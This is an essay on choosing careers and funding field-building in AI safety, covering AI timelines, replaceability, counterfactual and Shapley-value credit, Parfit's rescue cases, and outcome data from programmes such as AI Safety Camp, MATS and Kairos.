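In an interview with Qureshi in May 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau in AI progress. He takes early arrival seriously, partly because forecasters with good records told him in February that there might be a 10% chance of AI automating its own research that year. But he doesn't think everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline, since a fresh graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage.

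If the student has 2 years in the first scenario, 10 in a middle one and 30 in the plateau (illustrative numbers), then under the deadline rule a year of study has to raise their yearly output by 100%, 11% or 3% respectively to break even.

She has to choose once, without knowing which scenario she is in, so she has to compare the expected amounts of work rather than average those percentages. If the three scenarios are equally likely, she expects 14 years of work without the extra study and 13 with it, so the extra year has to add only about 8%. The long scenarios dominate this average because they contain most of the work. If a year of work in the first scenario is worth ten times as much as one in the others, the requirement rises to 25%, the same as at a 20% discount rate.

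The tenfold weight might suit the senior official, who could influence a decision about AI next month. It is probably much too high for a new graduate, who has few ways to influence anything important by 2029. The leverage in the formula is per unit of useful work, so a person who can do almost none in the first scenario should barely let that scenario affect her plans. The official should therefore hesitate to take a year out for a master's degree, even though the same degree would help the graduate.

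Todd also thinks many people underestimate how soon they could start. He says organisations working on AI risk badly need people in operations, communications and policy, and that someone without a background in AI can move into such a role in a couple of months. If he's right, a student who believes she needs a doctorate before she can help is often comparing it with six years of doing nothing, which makes almost any doctorate look worthwhile. A doctorate has to add much more to be better than six years of competent policy work.

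He is less keen on training for a job just because AI will take longer to automate it. He thinks a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because the pay gap is still large and might take a long time to close. He recommends looking for the parts of white-collar work that are hardest for AI, such as management and messy problems that depend on social skills, and moving on as the most valuable skills change. For a student choosing next term's courses, that favours skills she can use within a year or two over a specialism that would become useful only in 2034.

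## How much of the result would have happened anyway

Some of the work that students do with a funder's money would often have happened without it, because another applicant would have taken a student's place or she would have entered the field on her own a year or two later. A funder who expects a group of students to do three times as much work as one professional is assuming that none of the students' work would happen without the money.

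### When someone else would have taken the place

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagined a graduate called Sophie who could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire someone almost as good, who might save nine. By taking the job, Sophie would then save one extra life a week.

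The same reasoning applies to a student who wins the last place in a research fellowship. If she would do ten units of useful work there and the runner-up would do nine, she adds only one unit by accepting.

MacAskill argued that Sophie would do more good by taking a lucrative job and giving away two-thirds of her pay. Whoever took that job in her place would probably donate very little, so nearly all of her donations would be extra. He guessed that a typical graduate could make 40 times as much difference this way as by working for a charity. The graduate's donations could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and half of what the graduate would have achieved in the charity job would have happened anyway. Replaceability therefore contributes only a factor of two to the 40, much less than in Sophie's case, where nine-tenths of the benefit would have happened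 anyway.

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology. In its early days, the organisation had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and it worried that this had discouraged people from working at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours. Rieber (2015) described such a reaction in *The bittersweetness of replaceability*. Rieber had planned to save lives by researching infectious diseases, but concluded that even a successful applicant would only displace others who were roughly as good. Rieber was deeply depressed for a time while finishing a degree that no longer seemed useful.

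80,000 Hours still thought that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but said that usually nobody knows how much smaller. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. If there is a one-in-five chance that the student's place in the fellowship would stay empty without her, her expected contribution rises from 1 unit to 2.8 (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1). The best candidate may also be much better than the next. That raises the true impact of the strongest applicant more than that of the last one accepted, since the selectors probably saw little difference between the last one accepted and the runner-up.

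The displaced person is also free to do something else, which may displace somebody else. Todd (2012) called this the Iteration Effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis on replaceability, and argued that it invalidates the simple comparison between a worker and her replacement. Suppose the runner-up goes to a second organisation and does seven units of work there. If that organisation would otherwise have left the position unfilled, the student adds eight units in total by accepting the job. But if the runner-up displaces a third person who would have done six units there, and that person leaves the field, the student adds only two.

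When a student takes a job, the person who would have had it may take another, displacing someone else in turn. How much the field gains depends mostly on where this chain ends. If it ends with someone filling a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains a worker. If it ends with someone leaving the field, the number of workers stays the same, though they are in slightly better-matched jobs. Students are therefore harder to replace where organisations struggle to hire than where applicants struggle to find positions. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, 2014) makes the general point that replaceability varies between industries with the supply of workers and the demand for them. If Todd is right that organisations working on AI risk are short of people in operations and policy, a student is probably less replaceable there than in a popular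 research fellowship.

The displaced person's next job may not count for much, though. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a post from an equally suitable candidate may mainly be advancing that candidate's priorities. If the runner-up cares most about animal welfare and goes to work on that, the seven units are real but do nothing to reduce existential risk. If the runner-up works on making AI systems more capable, a student who fears fast AI progress might count those units as a loss.

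How much the student adds also depends on whom the fellowship would have picked instead of her. *Replaceability v contextualized worthiness* describes people who worry that somebody, somewhere in the world, would do a role better than they would. That is almost always true, but a better person who hasn't applied isn't the relevant replacement. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

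### Bringing people in, or bringing them in sooner

Some of the people whom students recruit might also have entered the field anyway. Recruiting someone who would never otherwise have entered is called conversion, and recruiting someone who would have entered later is called acceleration. Wage's haste consideration is about conversion, since his recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. Many people who join a university group on AI safety were already interested, so acceleration is probably common.

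Suppose a recruit works in the field for 40 years. If she would otherwise have started two years later and retired at the same age, the recruiter has accelerated her career and added two years of work. If she would otherwise never have joined, the recruiter has converted her and added all 40. With no discount, acceleration is therefore worth 5% as much as conversion. At a 20% research discount rate, each year of work is worth 0.8 times the year before, so the 40 years are worth about five years of work today and the first two are worth 1.8 (1 + 0.8). Acceleration is then worth 36% as much as conversion (1 − 0.8²).

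| | Conversion | Two years' acceleration | Acceleration ÷ conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 40 years | 2 years | 5% |
| 20% discount, recruit can start now | 5.0 years | 1.8 years | 36% |
| 20% discount, recruit can start in eight years | 0.84 years | 0.30 years | 36% |

The discount lowers both values, but it lowers the value of conversion much more, because most of a converted person's work is decades away. The last row is for a recruit who has eight years of training left. This delay lowers both values in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

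The ratio falls in between if we use a forecast without any allowance for neglect. If we count expected years of work before transformative AI, starting in January 2027 instead of January 2029 is worth 23% as much as a conversion on Kokotajlo's older forecast and 16% as much on the Metaculus forecast.

In practice, nobody knows whether a given recruit would have joined the field anyway. If there is a 90% chance that a student would have joined two years later, recruiting her is worth 14.5% as much as recruiting someone who would never have joined, assuming no discount rate, and 42% as much at a 20% rate. A course full of students who were already interested therefore looks like a poor investment to someone who thinks there is plenty of time, but a reasonable one to someone who thinks time is short. The second person has less reason to ask whether the students would have joined anyway and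 more reason to ask how soon they will be useful.

Acceleration can also do harm. Suppose the student would have spent those two years on study that raised her later output by 56%. At a 20% rate, the recruiter gains nothing by getting her to skip it, and at any lower rate the field is worse off.

### When two people are responsible for one researcher

Most people who enter a field have had help from several others. Suppose a student joins a reading group, and the organiser introduces her to a mentor who supervises her first project. She goes on to become a researcher. If she would have given up had either of them been missing, each can truthfully say that there would be one researcher fewer without their own help, but adding their claims together counts her twice.

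Now suppose that either the organiser or the mentor would have been enough. If one hadn't found her, the other would have. Neither made a difference individually, so the credit they can claim adds up to zero.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that effective altruists should replace counterfactual impact with a measure that avoids both results. The Shapley value comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's work on cooperative games. To calculate it, imagine the contributors joining one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and take the average over all the possible orders. For the organiser, with one researcher as the unit:

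| | Organiser joins first | Mentor joins first | Organiser's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | Adds 0 | Adds 1 | ½ |
| Either is sufficient | Adds 1 | Adds 0 | ½ |

The mentor also gets a half in each case. Sempere gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Either would have been enough without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero and a Shapley value of half the value of calculus.

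The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that has four properties. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get the same amount, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the credit for two steps together is the sum of the credit for each. Sempere takes the last property to mean that it doesn't matter who acted first, and expects it to be the most controversial. He defends it with the example of a donor, Alice, who waits until Bob has given half the money for a project, pays the other half, and then claims the whole benefit because nothing would have happened without her.

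Sempere also applies the method to hiring. An organisation has one post, worth 100 units of impact, and several equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. With seven applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 87.5 and each applicant's is about 1.8. (He gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the values for six.) With one applicant, they split the 100 evenly. As the number of applicants grows, more of the credit goes to whoever created the post. For students, this suggests that once a fellowship has many good applicants for each place, paying for another place has more impact than persuading another person to apply.

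It is a rather odd way to give credit, though, because the applicant who gets the job and does the work receives 1.8, the same as each of the six who were rejected.

Shapley values also depend on how one counts the contributors. In another of Sempere's examples, a government vaccinates three million people and a small charity gets another 500,000 vaccinated by sending reminders. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, or 250,000. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to one-eleventh, or about 45,000, even though it has done the same work. A student organiser's share would similarly fall from a half to a quarter if the mentor also needed money from a funder and approval from a head of department, and both were counted as contributors.

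### Parfit's rescue missions

In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) had already argued against dividing up results in this way. He called the first mistake the Share-of-the-Total View, on which each person who helps produce a benefit produces an equal share of it.

In Derek Parfit's First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people must stand on a platform to lift them out. Five people are available, and the fifth could instead save ten other people alone. The Share-of-the-Total View credits each rescuer with an equal share of the lives saved, so it tells the fifth to join the other four, since his share would be twenty lives rather than ten. But the four would have saved the miners without him, so if he joins them, ten people die whom he could have saved.

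In the Second Rescue Mission, a hundred miners can be saved only if all four available people help, but one of the four could instead save fifty people elsewhere. His share of the hundred lives is 25, so on this view he should leave, even though the hundred miners would then die.

Parfit tried to repair the view by counting how a rescuer's arrival changes the others' shares. In the first case, he subtracted what the others lose. Four rescuers would have had 25 lives each and five have 20 each, so the fifth gets 20 minus the five lost by each of the other four, which is zero. In the second case, he added what the others gain, so the rescuer gets 25 plus 75, or 100. This gives the right answer in both cases, but the credits no longer divide up the total, because each of the four rescuers counts as saving all hundred miners. Parfit saw no objection to that, and held that the best act is the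 one that leaves people best off, however many others helped.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate that a speaker wins by two judges' votes to one. The speaker and the two judges who voted for them are each fully responsible for the victory, because each was necessary for it. It makes no sense to object that this adds up to three victories.

Parfit was writing about equal shares, but the Shapley value gives the same numbers in his two cases, 20 lives for joining the first mission and 25 for joining the second. A rescuer who compared those numbers with the lives he could save alone would therefore make both mistakes. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that this misuses it. If the other four have already decided to go, their decision is fixed and only one person is still choosing. With one person, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual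 impact, as Sempere notes. The reply is fair, but in making it they concede that a person who knows what the others will do should reason counterfactually.

Sempere's best argument is about people who are all still deciding. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, while Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10. The totals, if half the money for P achieves nothing, are:

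| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to Q | 10 | 20 |

If two donors both give to P, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15. If they give to Q and R instead, each can claim only 10, although the total is higher. Each donor's Shapley value, which is a share of the total, is 7.5 if they choose P and 10 if they choose Q and R. Sempere concludes that people who maximise their own counterfactual impact will choose P, whereas people who maximise their Shapley values will choose Q and R.

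Counterfactual reasoning tells Alice to give to P only if she expects Bob to give there too. If she expects him to give to R, her $1,000 adds nothing at P and 10 at Q. Parfit discussed a puzzle with this structure, which he took from the philosopher Donald Regan, in his unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988). He answered that each person should predict what the other will do, and that two people who both want the best outcome can usually predict that the other will aim for it. With these numbers, Alice should give to P only if she thinks Bob is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and she could ask him what he plans to do.

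The draft also matters in the other kind of case, where either person would have been enough. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither made the victim worse off, yet both surely acted wrongly. Parfit concluded at the time that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, or right because it belongs to a set that together does good. He called it the Second Mistake to look only at the effects of single acts.

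Other philosophers disagreed about this, and *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) summarises two of their views. Jackson argued that consequentialists don't need to avoid the supposed mistake. Eggleston accepted that it was a mistake, but thought Parfit was now committed to saying that merely taking part can matter morally, which is hard to reconcile with telling the fifth rescuer to stay away from the miners.

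By 1988 Parfit had decided that the mistake was his. He wrote that when I ask what I should do, other people's actions are part of the circumstances, and we never need to appeal to what a group does together. He also distinguished the act that would turn out best from the act a person has most reason to choose, given what she knows. Suppose some miners are all in one of two shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing one floodgate saves ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. She has most reason to close the third, even though one of the other two would certainly save more.

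That largely solves the organiser's problem. He can know only afterwards, if at all, whether the mentor would have reached the student without him. If he thinks there is a 70% chance of that when he decides whether to run the group, he should expect to contribute 30% of a researcher. Newton, similarly, couldn't count on Leibniz to invent calculus. If the organiser becomes certain that the mentor would reach everyone he could reach, his expected contribution is zero, and he should find another campus or spend his time on something else. Parfit compared this kind of situation to adding a pint of water for thirsty men to a cart that is already full.

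In large campaigns, one person's chance of changing the result is tiny. *Reasons and Persons* uses the example of an American presidential election, in which a vote in a large marginal state might have one chance in a hundred million of deciding the result. With two hundred million Americans affected, the vote is still worth casting if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gives up by voting. A student's comment on a draft rule might be worth sending for the same reason, but only if the decision is really close. Another signature on a petition that everyone ignores has no chance of changing the result.

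### Deciding what to fund and dividing the credit

The dispute is easier to resolve if we separate choosing what to do next from dividing the credit for what has already happened. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* treats them together. It calls the Shapley value, which assigns each contributor a fair share of the credit, "indisputably correct" for people who cooperate, and warns that people who over-count their own contribution will make worse decisions. That may be true, but using a fair share instead of the counterfactual doesn't necessarily improve those decisions.

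A funder might value a new researcher at $60,000 and support both a student group and a mentoring programme, which together produce one new researcher. She could judge each programme by what she would lose by closing it, or by its Shapley value, which is always $30,000.

| How the result depends on them | Cost of group, mentoring | Judged by the loss from closing each | Judged by Shapley value | Best choice |
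|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | $40,000, $40,000 | Keep both | Close both | Close both |
| Both are necessary | $10,000, $40,000 | Keep both | Close the mentoring | Keep both |
| Either is sufficient | $10,000, $20,000 | Close both | Keep both | Keep only the group |

Each method fails in two of the three cases. The funder could make the counterfactual method work in the last case by closing the mentoring and then recalculating, since the group would then be necessary. That doesn't help in the first case, where each programme looks worth keeping as long as the other exists. But she controls both budgets, so she can compare all the combinations and pick the best without deciding which programme gets credit for the researcher.

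If there are two funders, each has to predict what the other will do, and they would do better to talk. Treating the other funder's money as fixed can also be short-sighted when they meet every year, because a funder who always waits for someone else to pay first, like Alice, may find that the others start waiting too.

Dividing credit is useful for other purposes, such as counting how many researchers ten programmes have produced between them. Adding up the programmes' counterfactual claims could give the wrong total, because several programmes may claim the same person. Shapley values add up to the right total, as would any rule that split exactly one unit of credit per researcher among the programmes. Shapley values could also help to share out a prize.

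Praise is different because there is no fixed amount to divide. Parfit wrote in the 1988 draft that we shouldn't assume there is a fixed quantity of blame to share out, and that his two murderers don't each deserve half the blame a single murderer would. By the same reasoning, the organiser and the mentor can both be fully proud of the researcher they helped. Double counting becomes a problem only if both claim her work in grant applications and one funder adds the claims together.

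### What the student would have done instead

So far the student who takes the fellowship place has had no other plans. In Parfit's rescue missions the answer turns on what the rescuer could do elsewhere, and the same is true of her. If the runner-up is the only other person affected:

Effect of taking the place = (her work with it − her work without it) − (runner-up's work with it − runner-up's work without it)

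Suppose again that she would do ten units of work in the fellowship and the runner-up would do nine. Without the fellowship, she would do six units as an assistant in a professor's lab, and the runner-up would do two. The effect of her taking the place is then (10 − 6) − (9 − 2), or −3 units, so the field would be better off if she let the runner-up have it, even though she is the better candidate.

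This gives selectors a reason to consider who would gain most from a place as well as who is best, which they could do by asking applicants about their alternatives. It is a weaker reason for a student to turn down an offer, since she usually knows nothing about the runner-up. If the runner-up has an equally good alternative, the result goes back to +1.

For many students the alternative is study, which is useful later, so its value depends on the discount rate. Suppose a student is two years from starting full-time research and could spend this summer either in a fellowship or studying statistics, which would make all her later work 5% more productive. At a 20% discount rate, a career that starts in two years is worth about 3.2 years of work today, so studying statistics is worth 0.16 of a year, or about two months. If the fellowship taught her nothing, it would have to produce more than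 two months of useful research that the runner-up for her place wouldn't have done. That is a lot to expect from a beginner's first project. But the fellowship would probably teach her something too, so its research would only have to make up for the difference between what she'd learn there and what she'd learn by studying statistics.

If she has 38 years of work ahead of her and we apply no discount, the same 5% is worth almost two years of work. Hardly any summer fellowship could match that through its research alone, so she should choose whichever option teaches her more. If she would otherwise have spent the summer serving coffee, she gives up only her wages, and the comparison is again with the runner-up.

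## What the record of student programmes shows

Programmes for students and other newcomers to AI safety publish a good deal about where their participants end up, but much less about what those people would have done otherwise or how long they took to become useful. Many also take graduates and people in mid-career, so their results apply only partly to a second-year undergraduate.

### AI Safety Camp

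AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks with a mentor. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many participants became researchers who would otherwise never have joined the field. The organisers paid Arb Research $10,000 for the assessment, and both of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, though Holton investigated independently.

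A survey of the 249 participants from every camp got 24 replies. Four of the 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. But people who loved or hated a programme are more likely to answer a survey. If the camp was pivotal for none of the 225 who didn't reply, the rate drops to 1.6%.

Holton and Yagudin also looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Not counting the camp project and its follow-ups, 21 had published work on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin trusted this figure more than the assessment's 1.6%, and estimated with 70% confidence that the rate for future camps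 would be 5–10%.

With only eight people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% because of sampling error alone. The choice of whom to count probably matters more. Some of the eight may already have been heading for AI safety, since they had heard of the field and chosen to apply. But the filter would also have excluded a machine-learning researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch to safety, and who could be useful much sooner than a beginner. Holton had expected almost everyone to be heading into the field already, and was surprised to find clear examples of people who weren't.

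The 7.9% excludes the value of bringing people into the field sooner. Suppose the camp converted the eight and brought the other 13 into the field two years sooner. At a 20% research discount rate, two years' acceleration is worth 36% as much as a conversion, so the 13 would add the equivalent of 4.7 conversions. With no discount, they would add the equivalent of less than one. The 7.9% therefore understates the camp's value to a funder who heavily discounts later research.

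Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000. If 5–10% of participants became researchers, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, and they thought $12,000 to $30,000 most likely. If only 1.6% did, the cost would be roughly $38,000 to $190,000.

One reader pointed Holton to the Center for AI Safety's models. Holton assumed that a new researcher does ten quality-adjusted years of work, which at $30,000 per researcher gives 333 QARYs per $1M. Another reader, Joel Becker, objected that this was much too optimistic, because at the Center's 20% discount rate even an endless career is worth only five years of work today. The Center also counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton recalculated, taking ten consecutive years as worth about 4.5 and assuming that half the recruits become scientists and the rest contribute nothing:

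333 × 0.45 ÷ 2 ≈ 75 QARYs per $1M

He added that newcomers don't start straight away, and that a three-year delay would halve this again (0.8³ is 0.51). That leaves about 38, which is twice the Center's estimate for the MLSS summer course and about a quarter of its estimate for a student group. The comparison is loose because the Center also adjusted for ability and topic relevance.

### Where participants end up

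In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes. AI Safety Camp was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Others rely on a headline figure, including the research fellowship MATS, the field-building organisation Kairos, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and LASR Labs, a small research programme:

| Programme | Reported outcome | How it arrived at the figure |
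|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 8 of 101 plausibly changed career because of it | Outside assessors traced publications |
| MATS | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security | Its own count |
| Kairos | About 80 people in full-time roles | Its own search, checked by hand |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | No published definition or method |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Appears only in recruitment posts |

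Only the first row is an attempt to measure counterfactual impact. The others count people who are now in the field, including those who would have entered it without the programme.

Kairos supports organisers of university groups through its Pathfinder fellowship and runs SPAR, a part-time research programme. Kairos (2026) found 80 past participants with full-time jobs in AI safety, using an AI agent to search for them and checking each result by hand. Kairos has said elsewhere that it trained over 1,000 people in just under two years, so the 80 are perhaps 8% of its participants. The similarity to AI Safety Camp's 7.9% is a coincidence. Some of the 80 would have found such jobs without Kairos, and many of the other participants probably haven't finished their degrees. Kairos doesn't separate student groups from its other programmes, so the clearest recent figure for a university group is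 still the 15 members at Georgia Tech who found roles in one academic year.

MATS has trained 446 fellows in four years and says around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. In a 2024 survey of its alumni, 46% replied. Of those, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers often live on grants, so a person can count as working in the field even if no organisation has hired them.

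MATS (2026) also analysed survey replies from 123 alumni in late 2025, but the results are hard to use. According to the table, 83–100% of respondents in each cohort are at AI safety organisations, but the summary gives 50–80% or more. The summary also ranks connections and a stronger CV above skills as benefits of the programme, although more people credited skills (32) than a stronger CV (30) or connections (24). MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply, and treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

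Another researcher went through the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships and also found that about 80% were still in AI safety, though this was a quick judgement without a formal definition. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, advises caution about the figure and suggests that short or remote programmes may do worse.

The same 647 profiles show how easily several programmes can count the same person. They include 139 alumni (21.5%) who had done at least one other fellowship. One researcher described going from AI Safety Camp to an online course, two rounds of MATS and then a grant for independent research. The camp, the course, MATS and the funder could each report that researcher as a success.

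### What participants say they would have done

MATS has asked its alumni about this more directly than most programmes have. In its 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers makes the result look firmer than it is, because someone who says "possibly" may well have published anyway. MATS also reported that 10% of alumni thought the programme had sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

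According to MATS, the founder of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said that it would not exist without the fellowship. This is easier to believe than a fellow's claim about how much the programme helped, because a founder usually knows where he met his colleagues and when he decided to start. A fellow who has just spent three months with a good mentor knows less about what they would have achieved by spending that time differently.

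In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. According to the audit, people this motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway. That seems right for many of them, but a motivated person can still fail to find a mentor. MATS reported that 48% of scholars in the winter 2023–24 programme were studying for a degree. These scholars would have continued their degrees without the fellowship, so its effect depends mostly on how much research they would have done alongside their studies.

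*ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 90% of the course's students had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and 29% had completed an introductory course or reading group on AI safety. A programme with students like these is more likely to speed up their entry into the field than to persuade them to enter it. The organisers got every graduate to fill in an anonymous survey by making the stipend conditional on it. Other programmes could presumably do the same, although the method misses students who drop out.

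In 2020, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, asked people who were already doing longtermist work (work to improve the long-run future), or seemed likely to, what had led them there. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes the respondents, who came from several cause areas. Open Phil asked about influences in several ways, which produced different measures of each influence's importance.

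Coefficient Giving ran a survey in 2023 that was similar to an earlier one. Each survey reached a few hundred people at most, according to its *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. One question asked respondents to name their four most important influences without prompting, and the answers included partners and natural curiosity as well as programmes. 80,000 Hours reports that over 60% of the people Coefficient Giving surveyed cited a specific field-building project among the most important factors.

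Respondents named these projects without being prompted, which is decent evidence that people in the field value them. The survey is much weaker evidence about how often the projects work, because it would not have reached someone who took a course and then went into banking. If 60% of the people who left had also taken part in these projects, the projects might have made no difference to who stayed. Coefficient Giving was also partly evaluating its own grants.

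### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

A programme could learn more by following the applicants it nearly accepted. Suppose 80 of 100 alumni work in AI safety two years later. If 50 of 100 similar applicants who narrowly missed a place do too, the programme has added about 30 people to the field. If 70 do, it has added only about 10. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published such a comparison.

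MATS would be a good place to try it. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 programme, and it made around 120 offers and put 63 applicants on a waiting list. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors later rated them. The last people accepted were therefore probably much like the first people rejected.

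The specialist proposed comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off (regression discontinuity). Programmes already have the application scores, and many career outcomes are public, so programmes wouldn't need to change how they select people. Even a simple comparison of one MATS cohort with its waiting list could detect a large effect. If 80% of those with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list ended up in the field, the gap would be too big to attribute to chance, though a ten-point gap could easily be luck.

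Some people on the waiting list, which serves as the comparison group, would get into MATS later or join another fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26% of applicants had applied before. The comparison would therefore show how much MATS adds beyond the next best option.

Ryan Kidd of MATS thought a randomised trial would be a poor use of time because its mentors are volunteers who want the strongest fellows, and because the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are fair objections to assigning places by lottery, but they hardly apply to looking up what past applicants are doing. He also said that Coefficient Giving had evaluated MATS in detail several times. It has not published those evaluations.

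Others pointed out that a few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's impact, and a comparison at the cut-off would not measure their impact. The specialist answered that exceptional applicants are the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Either way, results at the cut-off would help a funder decide whether to pay for more places, but would be less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist at all.

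The audit has already had some effect. Soon afterwards, ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, published its own impact assessment. It included a response rate and the full cost per outcome, and ML4Good said it would aim to track rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### Jobs and mentors

Even a programme that converts every participant adds little if nobody can employ them. Plenty of people want to do research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications are weak, but says the number of strong ones has risen too.

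Mentors are much scarcer. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little supervision even when they have money for more staff. This is a summary of impressions, mostly about technical work, from an organisation that trains researchers. But MATS had little reason to exaggerate the shortage, because a shortage makes MATS's own graduates harder to place.

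Under these conditions, an additional junior researcher will often take a job that a similar candidate would otherwise have had. Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp compared the cost of producing a new researcher, about $40,000, with the $80,000 a year it takes to fund an existing one. In a related objection, Kidd argued that training and mentorship limit the field more than money does, so a funder can't simply choose between new researchers and existing ones.

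A programme can also produce mentors. Several MATS mentors say the programme helped them learn to lead research, and AI Safety Camp deliberately accepts less experienced project leads who learn by doing. That makes the camp easier to expand but probably makes supervision less reliable. This benefit also arrives late, because a student has to become a competent researcher before she can supervise anyone.

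Students who don't want to do research may have better prospects. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest gap was in generalists, who run projects, organisations and programmes. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, generalist vacancies seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. But the shortage is most acute for senior people who also know the field well, and a recent graduate can't fill that gap. A graduate who has organised a student group has at least some relevant experience, and few programmes have trained anyone for this work.

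Figures on how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would show which jobs are actually hard to fill. The audit found no public study that used such figures.

### How soon participants become useful

When Kairos began in 2024, it estimated that its most talented participants would take one to three years to have an impact, so it considered moving much of its effort elsewhere. It now estimates five to nine months. At a 20% research discount rate, that delay would remove 9–15% of the value of their work, compared with 20–49% under the old estimate.

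The new estimate covers only the most promising participants, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder. People who start a job quickly are more likely to look promising, which makes the lag for this group seem shorter. Kairos published the estimate when it announced $50 million in funding and a large expansion, and it gave no figures for individual participants. The lag may well have fallen, but an ordinary second-year undergraduate will probably need more than nine months to become useful.

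MATS's figures suggest a longer wait, even for people who have already had some training. In its 2025 survey, about 77% of respondents from earlier cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 36% of those from the two most recent cohorts. Part of the difference may come from who replied. Many fellows also need more funded time before they look for a job. Kidd wrote in early 2024 that 63% of past scholars had applied for money to continue for at least four months, and that 85% of those had received it.

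Kairos attributes the faster pace mainly to urgency, because more people are leaving university or well-paid jobs to work directly on AI safety. This brings their first useful work forward but doesn't shorten their training, and some will have left before they were ready.

AI tools could shorten the training. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expected AI to match top experts by 2028 and would already give less priority to people at the earliest stages. Another replied that newcomers don't need five years of research experience to contribute, especially now that models can fill gaps in their knowledge, and that most of the impact of people in AI safety doesn't come from research.

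The people MATS interviewed had seen AI tools help experienced engineers more than beginners. An experienced engineer notices when AI-generated code is badly designed, but a junior one often accepts it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good judgement about what to research. Students might therefore finish their first projects sooner than they used to, but wait longer for their first jobs.
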